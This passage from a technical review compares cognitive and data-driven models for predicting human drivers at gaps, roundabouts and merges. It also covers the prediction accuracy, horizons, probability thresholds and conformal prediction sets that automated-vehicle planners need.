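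| Situation | Recordings | Drivers who went | Drivers who waited | Drivers who went too late for safe braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a faster lane | Drone film, German highways | 1,406 | 7,026 | 0 |
| Entering a roundabout | Drone film, Germany | 662 | 917 | 33 |
| Turning left across traffic | Driving simulator | 703 | 724 | 369 |

The last column shows the number of drivers who moved in when it was too late for the other car to brake safely. These cases matter most to a planner, but the road recordings contain only 33 of them.

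The program can run the prediction when the gap opens, when it has shrunk to a fixed size, or at the last moment that still allows safe braking. It trains each model on 80% of the cases and tests it on the rest. The test cases are either a random selection or those with the most unusual drivers, who accepted the smallest gaps or turned down the largest.

Besides displacement error, two scores measure how well a model predicts whether a driver will go. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of going to a randomly chosen driver who went than to one who waited. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The other score applies to predictions at the last moment for safe braking. It is the share of waiting drivers for whom the vehicle could hold its speed if the braking threshold were set just low enough to catch every driver who went. If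 the lowest probability given to a driver who went was 2%, the vehicle has to brake for everyone at 2% or more. One unusual driver can therefore determine the score, and a random fifth of the roundabout data contains only about seven drivers who went too late.

The 2022 benchmark compared six models, none of them cognitive. Two of them, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, are neural networks that predict paths. AgentFormer has ten times as many parameters as Trajectron++. The other four models predict only whether the driver goes. The simplest of these, logistic regression, turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

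Trajectron++ consistently beat the larger AgentFormer, perhaps because AgentFormer overfitted the small datasets. On lane changes, where the models had to predict about ten seconds ahead, a yes-or-no model had the best AUC in all 16 comparisons. Among the yes-or-no models, logistic regression had the best AUC in all 16 random tests but in only two of the 16 tests on unusual drivers. When the models had to judge unusual drivers at the last moment when the car could still brake safely, no single model did much better than guessing on both the roundabout and left-turn data.

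Schumann and colleagues left out the drift-diffusion model, the natural choice of cognitive model for their comparison, because they could not train it in a reasonable time on recordings in which nearly every case is different.

### What the unusual cases test

Suppose the test set contains one driver who turned left into a 3-second gap and another who waited at a 7-second gap. Any sensible model gives the second driver the higher probability of going, so it ranks this pair wrongly. Even a model that gave the exact probability of going at every gap size would rank them wrongly, because the test set contains only drivers whose choices were improbable.

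A poor score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities are wrong. To do well, a model has to use information other than gap size, such as the first movement of the waiting car. The test is also only partly about danger, because turning into a very short gap can cause a crash, while waiting at a very long one only wastes a few seconds.

### Turning Commotions into a predictor

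The Commotions model was too slow to fit to most recorded data. Schumann and colleagues made it about 10,000 times faster by running many simulations in parallel on a graphics processor and solving part of the mathematics exactly. They also had to simplify the roads, because the model represents two straight paths that cross at right angles. For each car, they estimated the most probable route to the place where the paths meet and used only the remaining distance along it. The model received the positions and speeds of two cars and no information about other traffic.

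To make a prediction, the program runs the simulation many times. The share of runs in which the waiting driver goes first is the predicted probability of going, and the same runs give the predicted time of entry. The team fitted the parameters by minimizing, over all cases, the average of

4 × |a − â| + (t − t̂)²

where a is 1 if the driver went and 0 if not, t is the time of entry, and the hats mark a simulated run. A wrong decision costs as much as a timing error of two seconds. A second version of the formula adds a penalty of up to 1 when the runs are too alike, which disappears once the entry times have a standard deviation of a tenth of a second.

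The model had 16 versions, which combined two formulas with three other either-or choices. One choice was whether the car with the right of way also reacts or holds its speed. Simulating its reactions rarely helped. On the unusual cases, the version in which that car held its speed was significantly better in 22% of comparisons and significantly worse in 7%. A predictor may not gain from simulating both drivers, even though simulated people in Commotions needed to reason about each other to reproduce some human behaviors.

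### What the comparison found

The team compared Commotions with Trajectron++ and logistic regression on the left turns, the roundabout entries and a new simulator dataset of cars crossing at right angles. Each model received only two moments of past movement, because Commotions can use only the current position and speed. The team tested the models on ten random splits of each dataset and one split that reserved the unusual drivers for testing. Three comparisons used displacement error and eight used the yes-or-no scores.

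| Commotions compared with | Test cases | Displacement error: better / no clear difference / worse | Yes-or-no scores: better / no clear difference / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Random | 3 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 5 / 2 |
| Trajectron++ | Unusual | 0 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 2 |
| Logistic regression | Random | 2 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 5 / 2 |
| Logistic regression | Unusual | 2 / 1 / 0 | 6 / 2 / 0 |

Commotions had the lowest displacement error. On random roundabout cases its average error was 1.08 m, compared with 1.43 m for Trajectron++ and 1.33 m for logistic regression. But Commotions does not produce paths on a real road. To score it, the program trained one copy of Trajectron++ on drivers who went and another on drivers who waited, then drew paths from the two copies in the proportions that Commotions predicted. The 1.08 m is therefore the error of the two models combined. Logistic regression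 was scored the same way and did worse, which Schumann and colleagues attribute to the fact that it doesn't predict an entry time. Commotions does, so the program could drop paths that didn't fit the predicted time.

On the yes-or-no scores, most differences between Commotions and Trajectron++ were too small to show which model was better. Of the five clear differences, four favored Trajectron++ and one favored Commotions. Trajectron++ had an advantage because it received positions in two dimensions, while Commotions received only distances. To estimate this advantage, the team tested logistic regression with each kind of input. On the left-turn and roundabout data, it did significantly better with two-dimensional positions in three of eight random comparisons and never significantly worse. Part of Trajectron++'s lead may therefore come from its richer input.

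The team concludes from the unusual cases that cognitive theory can make predictions more reliable outside the training data. Commotions uses such theory and predicted these cases better than logistic regression, which supports the conclusion. However, Trajectron++ uses no cognitive theory and did at least as well as Commotions. Logistic regression may also have done worse because it relies heavily on gap size, which is misleading in these cases.

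### Newer and larger learned models

In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) extended the testing program to 12 datasets and to networks that predict all road users together. They trained four networks newer than Trajectron++ (2020) on Argoverse 2, a large dataset recorded mostly in the United States, and tested them on German roundabout entries. They then trained the same networks on the German data. The table gives the best-of-six displacement error, so its figures cannot be compared with the 1.08 m for Commotions.

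| Network | Displacement error, US training (m) | Displacement error, German training (m) | AUC, US training | AUC, German training | Calibration error, German training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3.06 | 1.74 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.42 |
| FJMP | 5.81 | 2.02 | 0.966 | 0.990 | 0.26 |
| AutoBot | 5.00 | 1.65 | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.42 |
| Wayformer | 3.21 | 1.36 | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.50 |

With US training, the networks' displacement errors were about two to three times as large, but they still ranked drivers almost perfectly by how likely each was to go. Their probabilities were poor, with a calibration error of 0.5, which means they were off by 50 percentage points on average. A network could get that score on balanced data by ranking the drivers correctly while giving nearly all of them a probability close to zero. A planner that braked only above a set probability would then miss drivers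 whom the network had ranked correctly.

After training on German data, FJMP had the largest displacement error of the four models, but it had the best calibration and tied for the best AUC. Schumann and colleagues suggest that predicting road users together helps with decisions even when the predicted paths are less accurate. A short second round of training on German data brought most of the errors of a network first trained on US data close to those of a network trained only on German data.

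The results also depend on chance. When the team trained each network nine times on different parts of Argoverse 2, whether FJMP beat Wayformer on joint predictions depended on the split. The 2023 case study used ten random splits, which guards against this, but it drew them all from the same few cases, so its significance tests rely on partly overlapping data.

The same four networks were sensitive to small distortions in their input. When Schumann and colleagues altered the recorded movements by up to 25 cm, in ways designed to mislead a predictor, Wayformer's displacement error on the roundabouts rose from 1.36 m to more than 10 m, while ADAPT's stayed under 2 m. Because the distortions were deliberate, the results are weak evidence of how the networks handle real drivers who behave unusually, but they show that two networks with similar AUCs can respond very differently to distorted input.

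These experiments leave part of the question about newer models open because they include no cognitive model, test the networks on randomly chosen roundabout entries instead of the unusual ones, and involve nothing on the scale of Waymo's research models. Other platforms make wider comparisons easier. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) converts 24 datasets to one format and scores every predictor on forecasts three seconds ahead, and *ScenarioCharacterization* (2026) offers tools for finding and labeling safety-relevant scenes across datasets. A team could use them to test both kinds of model on dangerous scenes selected by the situation instead of by how the driver acted.

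*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a cognitive model of drivers with ADAPT, a trained network, in an emergency where an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane. The cognitive model reproduced how people in a simulator escaped or collided, while ADAPT did not match them well. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers had tuned their own model by hand on this scenario, and data for training networks contain few such emergencies. The evidence for the cognitive model is stronger in a different scenario, where a car pulls out at a junction. Without further tuning, the model's typical reaction times came within about 0.2 seconds of people's.

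General-purpose language models are the largest learned models, and they can be tested without being fitted to driving data. Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, had OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drive both cars in a simplified merge. Once a second, each model received the speeds and distances in text and returned an acceleration plan. The team compared 110 runs per model with 962 human merges.

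| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap at the merge (m) | 3.85 | 9.28 | 3.84 |
| Effect of a greater projected lead on going first | Positive | Positive | Positive, weaker |
| Effect of greater speed on going first, at the same projected lead | Negative | None detected | Positive |

With the same projected lead, the faster car starts further back, and people in that position more often let the other car go first. Neither model reproduced this under the standard instructions. Removing one element of the instructions, such as the reminder of the previous plan, produced the effect in o3 but not in Gemini. Gemini's average gap almost exactly matched the human average, but it collided in a quarter of its runs, so the matching average did not show that it drove like a person. Both models date from 2025 and much stronger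 ones have replaced them, so the method is worth testing again before designers draw conclusions from these figures.

### How far these results reach

The case study covers three situations, each with two cars and two outcomes. Two of its three datasets come from simulators, where a mistake has no consequences. It doesn't test how a driver behaves among several cars, or how far she creeps forward before deciding. This restriction comes partly from the theory, since Commotions compares a small number of possible behaviors. Schumann and colleagues expect Commotions to remain limited to situations like gap acceptance.

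Small datasets also favor small models. The benchmark's models were trained on a few hundred to a few thousand cases per test, while Baniodeh and colleagues trained on 447,000 hours of driving. In the benchmark, models generally did better with ten moments of past movement than with two, so the case study's input limit probably held Trajectron++ back. The comparison was also slightly biased toward Commotions, because the team picked the two best versions of Commotions using the same test sets on which it then beat the other models.

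The scores don't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, which matters to the planner in the left-turn example. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 does not change a model's AUC, since the ranking stays the same, but it would make the vehicle hold its speed when it should slow. The case study reports no calibration score for Commotions. It shows that a cognitive model can compete with an older network when both receive little information, but not which family gives better probabilities for rare events.

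### Models that combine the two

The case study already includes one combined model, in which Trajectron++ generated paths and Commotions selected among them. On roundabouts, this cut the average displacement error by 24% compared with Trajectron++ alone. In the benchmark, the same procedure with yes-or-no models such as logistic regression reduced displacement error somewhat on roundabouts and left turns, but hardly at all on lane changes.

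A different approach builds a psychological limit into the network. People cannot shift their attention quickly from one thing to another, but the attention weights in a network can jump at every time step. *Leveraging Smooth Attention Prior for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (2022) penalizes such jumps, and the penalty improved predictions in a simulated double merge. Westerhout, Schumann and Zgonnikov (2023), in *Smooth-Trajectron++*, added it to Trajectron++:

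new loss = original loss + β × total change in attention weights between time steps

The experiments used five values of β from 0.01 to 10. On nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, the error in a vehicle's predicted final position after four seconds fell from 3.87 m to between 3.50 and 3.56 m, a reduction of 8 to 10%. For pedestrians it fell from 0.89 m to between 0.84 and 0.88 m. Training took about one and a half times as long.

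Two findings call for caution about this gain. The original developers of Trajectron++ reported a vehicle error of 2.20 m, which Westerhout and colleagues could not reproduce with the public code. The unexplained difference is more than four times the gain. The gain also barely changed when β grew a thousandfold, which is strange if the smoothness penalty caused it.

The penalty gave no consistent benefit on highway lane changes. For unusual drivers, it usually lowered the AUC when the models predicted as the gap opened, but four of the five versions beat the original when they predicted at a fixed gap size. Westerhout and colleagues suspect that the method helps mainly where cars and pedestrians mix, because the attention weights in Trajectron++ compare different types of road user.

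Cognitive rules can also narrow the choices before learning begins. Rahmani and colleagues describe a lane-change system that uses SOAR, a general simulation of human reasoning, to identify the possible decisions and reinforcement learning to choose among them. Conversely, a cognitive model can include a learned network. The active inference model's developers suggest using a network instead of simple physics to generate the futures that a simulated driver considers. That could extend the model to more complicated roads, but they have not yet tested it.

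### Evidence by use

Even when models are equally accurate, designers care about their speed and whether their predictions can be explained. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes a small model that makes ten-second predictions for 15 vehicles in under 3.5 milliseconds on one processor core. It predicted gap acceptance correctly in 83.6% of cases. Models that simulate a driver's reasoning, such as Commotions, are slower, but an engineer can examine their mechanisms one at a time.

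| Use | Family with the better evidence | Why | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine traffic | Data-driven | Handles many road users and road layouts; newer networks rank roundabout decisions almost perfectly | Probabilities can be badly calibrated; no test against a cognitive model with equal input |
| Rare situations | Cognitive for single emergencies; neither for unusual gap choices | The active inference model matched people at a junction it was not tuned on; Commotions beat logistic regression on unusual drivers but not Trajectron++ | Few real cases, mostly from simulators; the test on unusual drivers penalizes even correct probabilities |
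| Explanation | Cognitive | Parameters have meanings, and engineers can test a mechanism by removing it | Different mechanisms can fit the same behavior |
| Computing speed | Data-driven for whole scenes; simple formulas for a single choice | Networks don't simulate each driver's reasoning; a formula or lookup table can give one probability almost instantly | Large networks can still be too slow for a planner, and Commotions has become much faster |

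## How accurate must a prediction be?

Markkula and Dogar argue that a driver model needs to be accurate about the aspects of human behavior that most affect whether an encounter is safe, efficient and satisfying for the people in it, but can be crude about the rest. On their account, a designer can't set one accuracy requirement for the whole model.

### What the outcome is sensitive to

To find those aspects, Markkula and Dogar suggest imagining a drive among cars controlled by models instead of people, and asking how far the models could be simplified before the drive turned out differently.

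A driver model could be very simple if its only task is to follow the car ahead. A person driving among cars controlled by such a model might notice nothing odd if their speed and braking stayed within the usual human range. A model used for prediction must also allow for the occasional late reaction or violent stop, but a probability distribution that includes these extremes may be enough. The model probably doesn't need to represent where drivers look or how they decide.

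Merging requires much more of the simulated drivers. They would need to have consistent goals, signal their intentions with indicators or lane position, respond to other people's signals, and make room according to local custom. Markkula and Dogar present this list as a hypothesis and say that only experiments can show which items matter most.

Markkula and Dogar write that accuracy requirements vary with the context and that automated driving warrants particularly high standards, but they give no numerical threshold. They offer a type of experiment instead, in which researchers remove or degrade one part of a model and see whether encounters turn out differently. They add that researchers can't tell just by looking at a model learned from data which parts of behavior matter. Jeon and colleagues found a similar problem in driving networks, which got better at ignoring irrelevant vehicles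 with more training data but still struggled to identify the ones critical to safety.

When Mozaffari and colleagues replaced constant-velocity predictions with learned ones in highway merging, the change helped most when other vehicles were close. A safety measure based on time to collision improved by 9% overall and by 19% when another vehicle was within three meters. Braking and acceleration became only 1% smoother overall, but 20% smoother at close range.

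The multi-path planner of Bouzidi and colleagues tolerated an average error of 1.3 m, far more than the 8 cm that separates the top 20 entries on Waymo's leaderboard. But that result comes from one planner in 50 scenes, and errors in those scenes were larger than benchmark scores suggest. The network Wayformer had an average error of 0.50 m on data like its training data and 0.87 m in the simulated drives.

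The direction of an error matters as much as its size, but displacement error measures only size. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, with 0.85 m to spare on each side. A prediction that is wrong by one meter sideways puts part of the car in the next lane. At 50 km/h, an error of one meter along the lane changes the predicted arrival time by 0.07 seconds.

### How speed sets the deadline

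A vehicle approaching a point where another car may cross must start braking early enough to stop. Let v be its speed, d the delay before its brakes take effect, and a the rate at which it slows. It travels v × d during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking. Dividing the sum by v gives the shortest time gap at which it can start to respond:

latest time gap = d + v/(2a)

The table below is an illustration that assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds and the same braking rates as the left-turn example, 3 m/s² and 8 m/s². The delay is longer than the 0.3 seconds in that example to leave time for the brakes to build up force.

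| Speed | Latest time gap, braking at 3 m/s² | Latest time gap, braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.9 s (16 m) | 1.0 s (9 m) |
| 50 km/h | 2.8 s (39 m) | 1.4 s (19 m) |
| 100 km/h | 5.1 s (142 m) | 2.2 s (62 m) |
| 130 km/h | 6.5 s (235 m) | 2.8 s (100 m) |

A vehicle needs a prediction only for moves that start after these deadlines. At 50 km/h, if the waiting driver pulls out while the vehicle is at least 1.4 seconds away, it can detect her move and stop in time. If she pulls out later, it can avoid a collision only if it has already predicted the move and slowed down. At 100 km/h, the deadline is 2.2 seconds.

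Predictions become less certain the further ahead they look. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Ahead Should Autonomous Vehicles Start Resolving Predicted Conflicts?*, trained a neural network on drone recordings of intersections and motorways. The network estimates the probability that a vehicle will be at each point on the road at any moment in the next three seconds. The area that a vehicle might occupy stayed small at first and grew quickly after 1 to 1.5 seconds. It grew fastest when a driver was about to choose between directions, braking from high speed, or entering congested traffic.

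Comparing this with the table shows that a vehicle at 50 km/h can wait for a nearly certain prediction only if it is prepared to brake hard. At 100 km/h, even hard braking has to start before the prediction is nearly certain. The vehicle therefore has to act on probabilities or drive more slowly. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h reduces the warning needed for braking at 3 m/s² from 2.8 to 2.4 seconds, so a designer can partly make up for a weak predictor by choosing a lower speed.

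The formula applies to a fixed crossing point. When a car merges ahead, the automated vehicle only has to slow to that car's speed, so the difference in speed replaces v and time to collision replaces the time gap. If a car enters at 80 km/h in front of an automated vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, the automated vehicle must start braking at 3 m/s² when the time to collision is about 1.4 seconds. A merge on a motorway can therefore need less warning than a left turn on a city street, if the merging car doesn't brake.

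### How far ahead to predict

In *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2024) point out that developers usually base the prediction horizon, the length of time a prediction covers, on the length of the recordings in a dataset rather than on what the vehicle needs. In the 14 popular datasets they list, the longest horizon is eight seconds, and several stop at three.

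The simulations covered prediction horizons from zero to 20 seconds. In each run, a pedestrian crossed from the right, in plain view, in front of an automated vehicle travelling at 30, 40 or 50 km/h. At an average walking speed, the pedestrian would reach the middle of the vehicle's path just as it arrived. Combining the three vehicle speeds with 22 horizons and 100 walking speeds gave 6,600 runs. The predictions were always perfect, so the results would not depend on any one predictor's quality. The planner looked as far ahead as the predictions reached.

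| Shortest horizon that achieved | 30 km/h | 40 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collisions | 0.8 s | 1.2 s | 1.6 s |
| Least extra travel time | 8 s | 7 s | 8 s |
| Most comfortable braking | 10 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Best compromise of comfort and travel time | 8.8 s | 11.6 s | 12 s |

The horizons for avoiding collisions are close to the formula's deadlines for hard braking, which are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 seconds at these speeds. The horizons for comfort are much longer because the team counted braking as comfortable only below 0.89 m/s². At that rate, the formula gives 8.3 seconds at 50 km/h. The team classed anything above 1.89 m/s² as highly uncomfortable, so the 3 m/s² in the left-turn example would not feel gentle to passengers.

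Predicting only far enough ahead to be safe made trips slower than predicting further ahead. At 50 km/h, collisions stopped at a prediction horizon of 1.6 seconds, but the average delay was longest at 1.8 seconds, when the trip took 17.5% longer than it would have without a pedestrian. With a horizon of eight seconds, it took 9.8% longer.

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues recommend a prediction horizon of 11.8 seconds as a general guideline where pedestrians cross. This compromise comes closest to the best comfort and the best travel time when both count equally at all three speeds. The best horizon changes with the weights, and was 7.9 seconds for a driverless food delivery vehicle, which has no passengers, and 14.8 seconds for a taxi whose passenger is in no hurry.

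A designer can't simply apply the 11.8-second horizon to human drivers. The study used one planner and pedestrians who never reacted to the vehicle, and a car can enter the vehicle's path much faster than a person on foot. The longest horizons also slowed the planner. With a 20-second horizon, it updated its plan fewer than ten times a second, which made the braking jerky, so the study can't show whether longer predictions would help a faster computer. Most importantly, real predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend, and Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues left accuracy to later work.

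With imperfect predictions, looking further ahead can help or hurt. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compared horizons of three and eight seconds in simulated driving with reactive traffic. At the longer horizon, the driving score rose from 0.72 to 0.79 out of 1 with a predictor called HAICU but fell from 0.64 to 0.55 with another, Trajectron++. HAICU had larger displacement errors than Trajectron++ at both horizons but assigned better probabilities, as measured by log-likelihood. The score changes are only slightly larger than the margins of error, but they suggest that a planner can use a distant prediction if its probabilities are sound, even when its paths are less accurate.

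### How probable is probable enough?

The left-turn example weighed the risk of a collision against the harm of a small delay. Strictly, braking is a waste only if the other driver would have waited. Let C_false be the cost of braking needlessly, C_miss the cost of holding speed when she pulls out, and p the probability that she pulls out. Braking is the better choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, or

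p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

When a collision is far worse than a delay, this gives almost the same threshold as the simpler rule in that example.

As impact speed rises, C_miss rises and the threshold falls. The next table illustrates this with invented costs. A slight, unnecessary slowdown costs 1, and an unnecessary emergency stop costs 100 because the car behind may hit the vehicle. A collision at 25 km/h costs 10,000, and the cost grows with the square of the impact speed, as crash energy does.

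| Impact speed if the vehicle does nothing | Assumed cost of the collision | Slow slightly if p exceeds | Make an emergency stop if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 50 km/h | 40,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 100 km/h | 160,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 1,600 |

A vehicle is justified in easing off at a much lower probability of collision than in braking hard. Four seconds from a possible collision, it can still ease off, so it has reason to react to a small risk. At a second and a half, it can only brake hard and should need stronger evidence. If a designer sets one probability threshold for all braking, the vehicle will either brake hard for trivial risks or ignore risks that it could have avoided by easing off.

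The formula assumes that braking prevents the collision completely. If braking would only reduce the impact speed from 50 to 25 km/h, the harm avoided is 30,000 instead of 40,000, and the threshold for an emergency stop rises from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 300. The formula also assumes that the vehicle must act now or not at all. If the vehicle can watch the driver for another half second and still have the same response available, it loses nothing by waiting, and the prediction may improve. The thresholds therefore apply at the last moment when a response is still possible.

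How precise a probability p must be depends on how far it is from the threshold for slowing down. When p is far from the threshold, a large error can leave the decision unchanged. If a driver is 30% likely to pull out and the model gives 3%, the vehicle slows either way as long as the threshold is below 3%. Near the threshold, an error can change the decision, but slowing and holding speed then do nearly the same harm on average. The serious errors occur when the true p is far from the threshold and the model puts it on the other side. Underestimates can do far more harm than overestimates, which cause at most one needless slowdown. If the true p is 50 times the threshold and the model puts it below, holding speed does on average 50 times as much harm as slowing would have.

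Present models are not precise enough for a threshold such as 1 in 160,000. To check a probability that small for one type of encounter, engineers would need over a million recorded examples of that encounter. At high speed, a designer may do better to choose a cautious speed and following distance for the vehicle than to rely on the model's estimate of a very rare event.

### A budget for surprises

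A designer can also work backwards from an acceptable number of crashes. Suppose an automated vehicle meets ten drivers per mile who could enter its path, and one encounter in 10,000 is a surprise, meaning the driver does something the vehicle hadn't prepared for. The model is right 99.99% of the time, which is a good record, but in a million miles the vehicle has ten million encounters and 1,000 surprises.

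Human drivers in the Insurance Institute's comparison had about four police-reportable crashes per million miles. Even if surprises were the only cause of crashes, the vehicle would have to get through 996 of the 1,000 surprises without a crash to match that rate. In nearly all of those 996 cases, braking or the other driver's reactions would have to prevent the crash.

Whether braking is enough depends on how early the surprise comes. If surprises were spread evenly over time gaps from zero to five seconds, about 27% would fall inside the 1.4 seconds that a vehicle at 50 km/h needs for an emergency stop, and about 45% inside the 2.2 seconds needed at 100 km/h, leaving hundreds of unavoidable conflicts. Real drivers seldom pull out only a second ahead of another vehicle, so the true share of surprises that come too late for braking is much lower, but it would have to stay below 0.4%. The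 rate of these late surprises matters more than the overall rate, and in this example it can't exceed one in 2.5 million encounters.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a team would need about 7.5 million encounters, or 750,000 miles of driving, without a late surprise. Waymo's research recordings cover 5.6 million miles, which is enough, but strictly speaking the count restarts with each new version of the model.

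Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees*, measured a surprise rate on highway recordings. They reduced more than 140,000 three-second recordings from US 101 to 17 typical maneuvers and trained a network to list those a driver might make next. They then lowered the network's threshold for listing each maneuver until, in a separate set of recordings, the list always included what the driver did. When they set the thresholds with about 16,000 recordings, the network missed the real maneuver in 9 of every 10,000 new cases. With about 64,000, it missed 1.6 in 10,000, and the method guaranteed, with 99% confidence, a rate no higher than 3.9 in 10,000.

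Chen and colleagues write that a miss rate of 1.6 in 10,000 three-second periods isn't yet low enough for real driving. At 100 km/h, a car covers a mile in 58 seconds, or about 19 such periods, so this rate would produce roughly 3,000 missed maneuvers per million miles for each nearby car. They stress that a missed maneuver need not lead to an accident, and that the link between prediction errors and crashes needs more research.

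In their simulations, crashes also happened when the other cars chose only maneuvers that the predictor had listed. There were 27 collisions in 1,000 runs of 20 seconds each, nearly all of them after other cars had boxed the vehicle in and left it no safe path. Because those cars chose at random, they boxed the vehicle in more often than real drivers would. Better prediction could have prevented those collisions only by keeping the vehicle from getting boxed in.

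### Prediction sets

A model can predict a region that contains the other car's true position with a stated probability, such as 95%, instead of predicting one path. Statisticians call this region a prediction set. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which works with any predictor and assumes nothing about the shape of its errors. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses it to plan around moving obstacles.

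Engineers run the predictor on recordings that were not used to train it and measure the distance between each predicted position and the true one. With 999 recordings and a target of 95%, they take the 950th smallest error. If that error is 2 m, they draw a circle of radius 2 m around each new prediction. As long as new cases come from the same kind of traffic as the recordings, the circle will contain the true position at least 95% of the time. In general, for n recordings and a failure probability δ, the radius is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − δ) rounded up.

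Raising the probability requires more data. For 99.99%, the method needs at least 9,999 recordings. With exactly 9,999, the radius is the largest error among them.

This kind of calibration improves models' probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) adjusted the uncertainty estimates of two versions of a highway predictor. Afterwards, the predicted regions contained the true position close to 95% of the time, as intended.

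But the regions can be very large. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) built separate sets for different situations in nuPlan's driving logs, for predictions up to eight seconds ahead. The table gives the average area of a region at one moment.

| Situation | 80% sets | 90% sets | 95% sets |
|---|---|---|---|
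| Normal driving | 29 m² | 96 m² | 529 m² |
| Lane change | 69 m² | 233 m² | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 303 m² | 691 m² | 1,312 m² |

An area of 1,312 m² covers as much road as 375 m of a single lane. A vehicle that had to avoid a region that size around every car at a junction could hardly move. Even then, 95% is far below the probabilities in the surprise budget.

Shu and colleagues also estimated how long each prediction stays usable, using a risk limit they chose themselves. With 80% sets, predictions stayed usable for 3.9 seconds in normal driving, 1.1 seconds at intersections and 0.8 seconds in lane changes. A vehicle that needs ten seconds of prediction to brake comfortably therefore gets about one second at intersections and in lane changes, where drivers interact most. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) found similar growth in set size for vehicles, with 95% sets about ten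 times as large after 50 time steps as after 30.

### What wider sets cost

Enlarging the region a vehicle must avoid can never help it reach its goal sooner, because any path that stays clear of the larger region also stays clear of the smaller one inside it. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) proves this.

Li and colleagues estimated the effect on traffic flow. They assumed that an automated vehicle treats an area as occupied if it has a 99.9% chance of containing another car, adds a safety margin, and responds whenever the enlarged area blocks its path within a chosen time. They calculated traffic flow by dividing the other car's speed by the area it effectively occupies. The longer the vehicle looks ahead, the larger the area and the lower the flow.

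Traffic flow barely changed when vehicles responded up to about one second ahead, but it fell quickly beyond 1.5 seconds. At three seconds, it was 55% lower where paths cross and 30% lower elsewhere. On motorways, responding 2.5 seconds ahead reduced lane capacity from about 2,400 to 1,750 cars per hour. Li and colleagues conclude that responding later than 1.5 seconds ahead reduces safety without improving flow, and that vehicles can respond earlier on motorways than at intersections.

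These losses are for an extreme case in which every vehicle applies the rule all the time, and they depend on one model of how automated vehicles keep their distance. Li and colleagues call the 1.5-second limit universal because human driving is almost perfectly predictable within that time, but their evidence comes from one set of recordings. They expect the limit to change if vehicles can detect turn signals, since better information would shrink the area.

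How much space the vehicle must give up also depends on how the planner uses the set. A planner that needs one path avoiding the whole region loses all of that space. One that prepares a separate path for each possible future, as Da proposed, can wait to choose until the other driver's movement has ruled out some of those futures.

### When the stated probability stops holding

A 95% prediction set is right 95% of the time on average across all the cases that the recordings represent. It can be right 99% of the time on straight roads and 70% at left turns and still meet its target. To avoid this, Shu and colleagues calibrated each situation separately, though they used only four broad categories. Their 95% sets contained the whole true path in 99% of normal driving and 94% of lane changes.

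A change in what drivers do can break the guarantee more easily than a change of city. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested prediction sets for a constant-velocity predictor on nuScenes. The errors in Boston and Singapore were almost the same. But sets calibrated on straight driving and tested on turning vehicles needed a correction for the difference before they contained the truth 90% of the time, as intended. A designer who calibrates on all traffic together, most of which goes straight, should therefore check turns separately.

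Other drivers' behaviour can also change in response to the vehicle itself. Suppose engineers calibrate a set on encounters where the vehicle approached the junction at a steady 50 km/h. The set reaches into the vehicle's lane, so the planner slows to 40 km/h. The waiting driver now has a gap of 5.4 seconds instead of 4.3 and is more likely to turn, so the set no longer describes her behaviour. New recordings would lead to a different set, which would change the vehicle's driving again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and shows that it can break the guarantee.

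Both that work and Binny's *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) address this by repeating the cycle. Engineers calibrate the set, let the vehicle drive with it, record how others respond and calibrate again until the set stops changing. Binny gives conditions under which this process settles, and reports success rates up to 9.6% better than other conformal prediction methods. The tests were simulations with two or three road users, so they don't show whether the process would settle in real traffic, where each round requires many encounters with real people.

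### Tolerances and standards

The distance at which a study counts a prediction as a miss may not be a suitable requirement for a designer to adopt. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, use one meter for predictions 2.4 seconds ahead at an intersection in Aachen, Germany, and describe it as a practical tolerance for their study, not a standardized safety boundary. Li and colleagues allow one meter sideways and between one and two meters along the road, depending on speed. Both choices make models comparable, but neither comes from a calculation of when a vehicle would crash.

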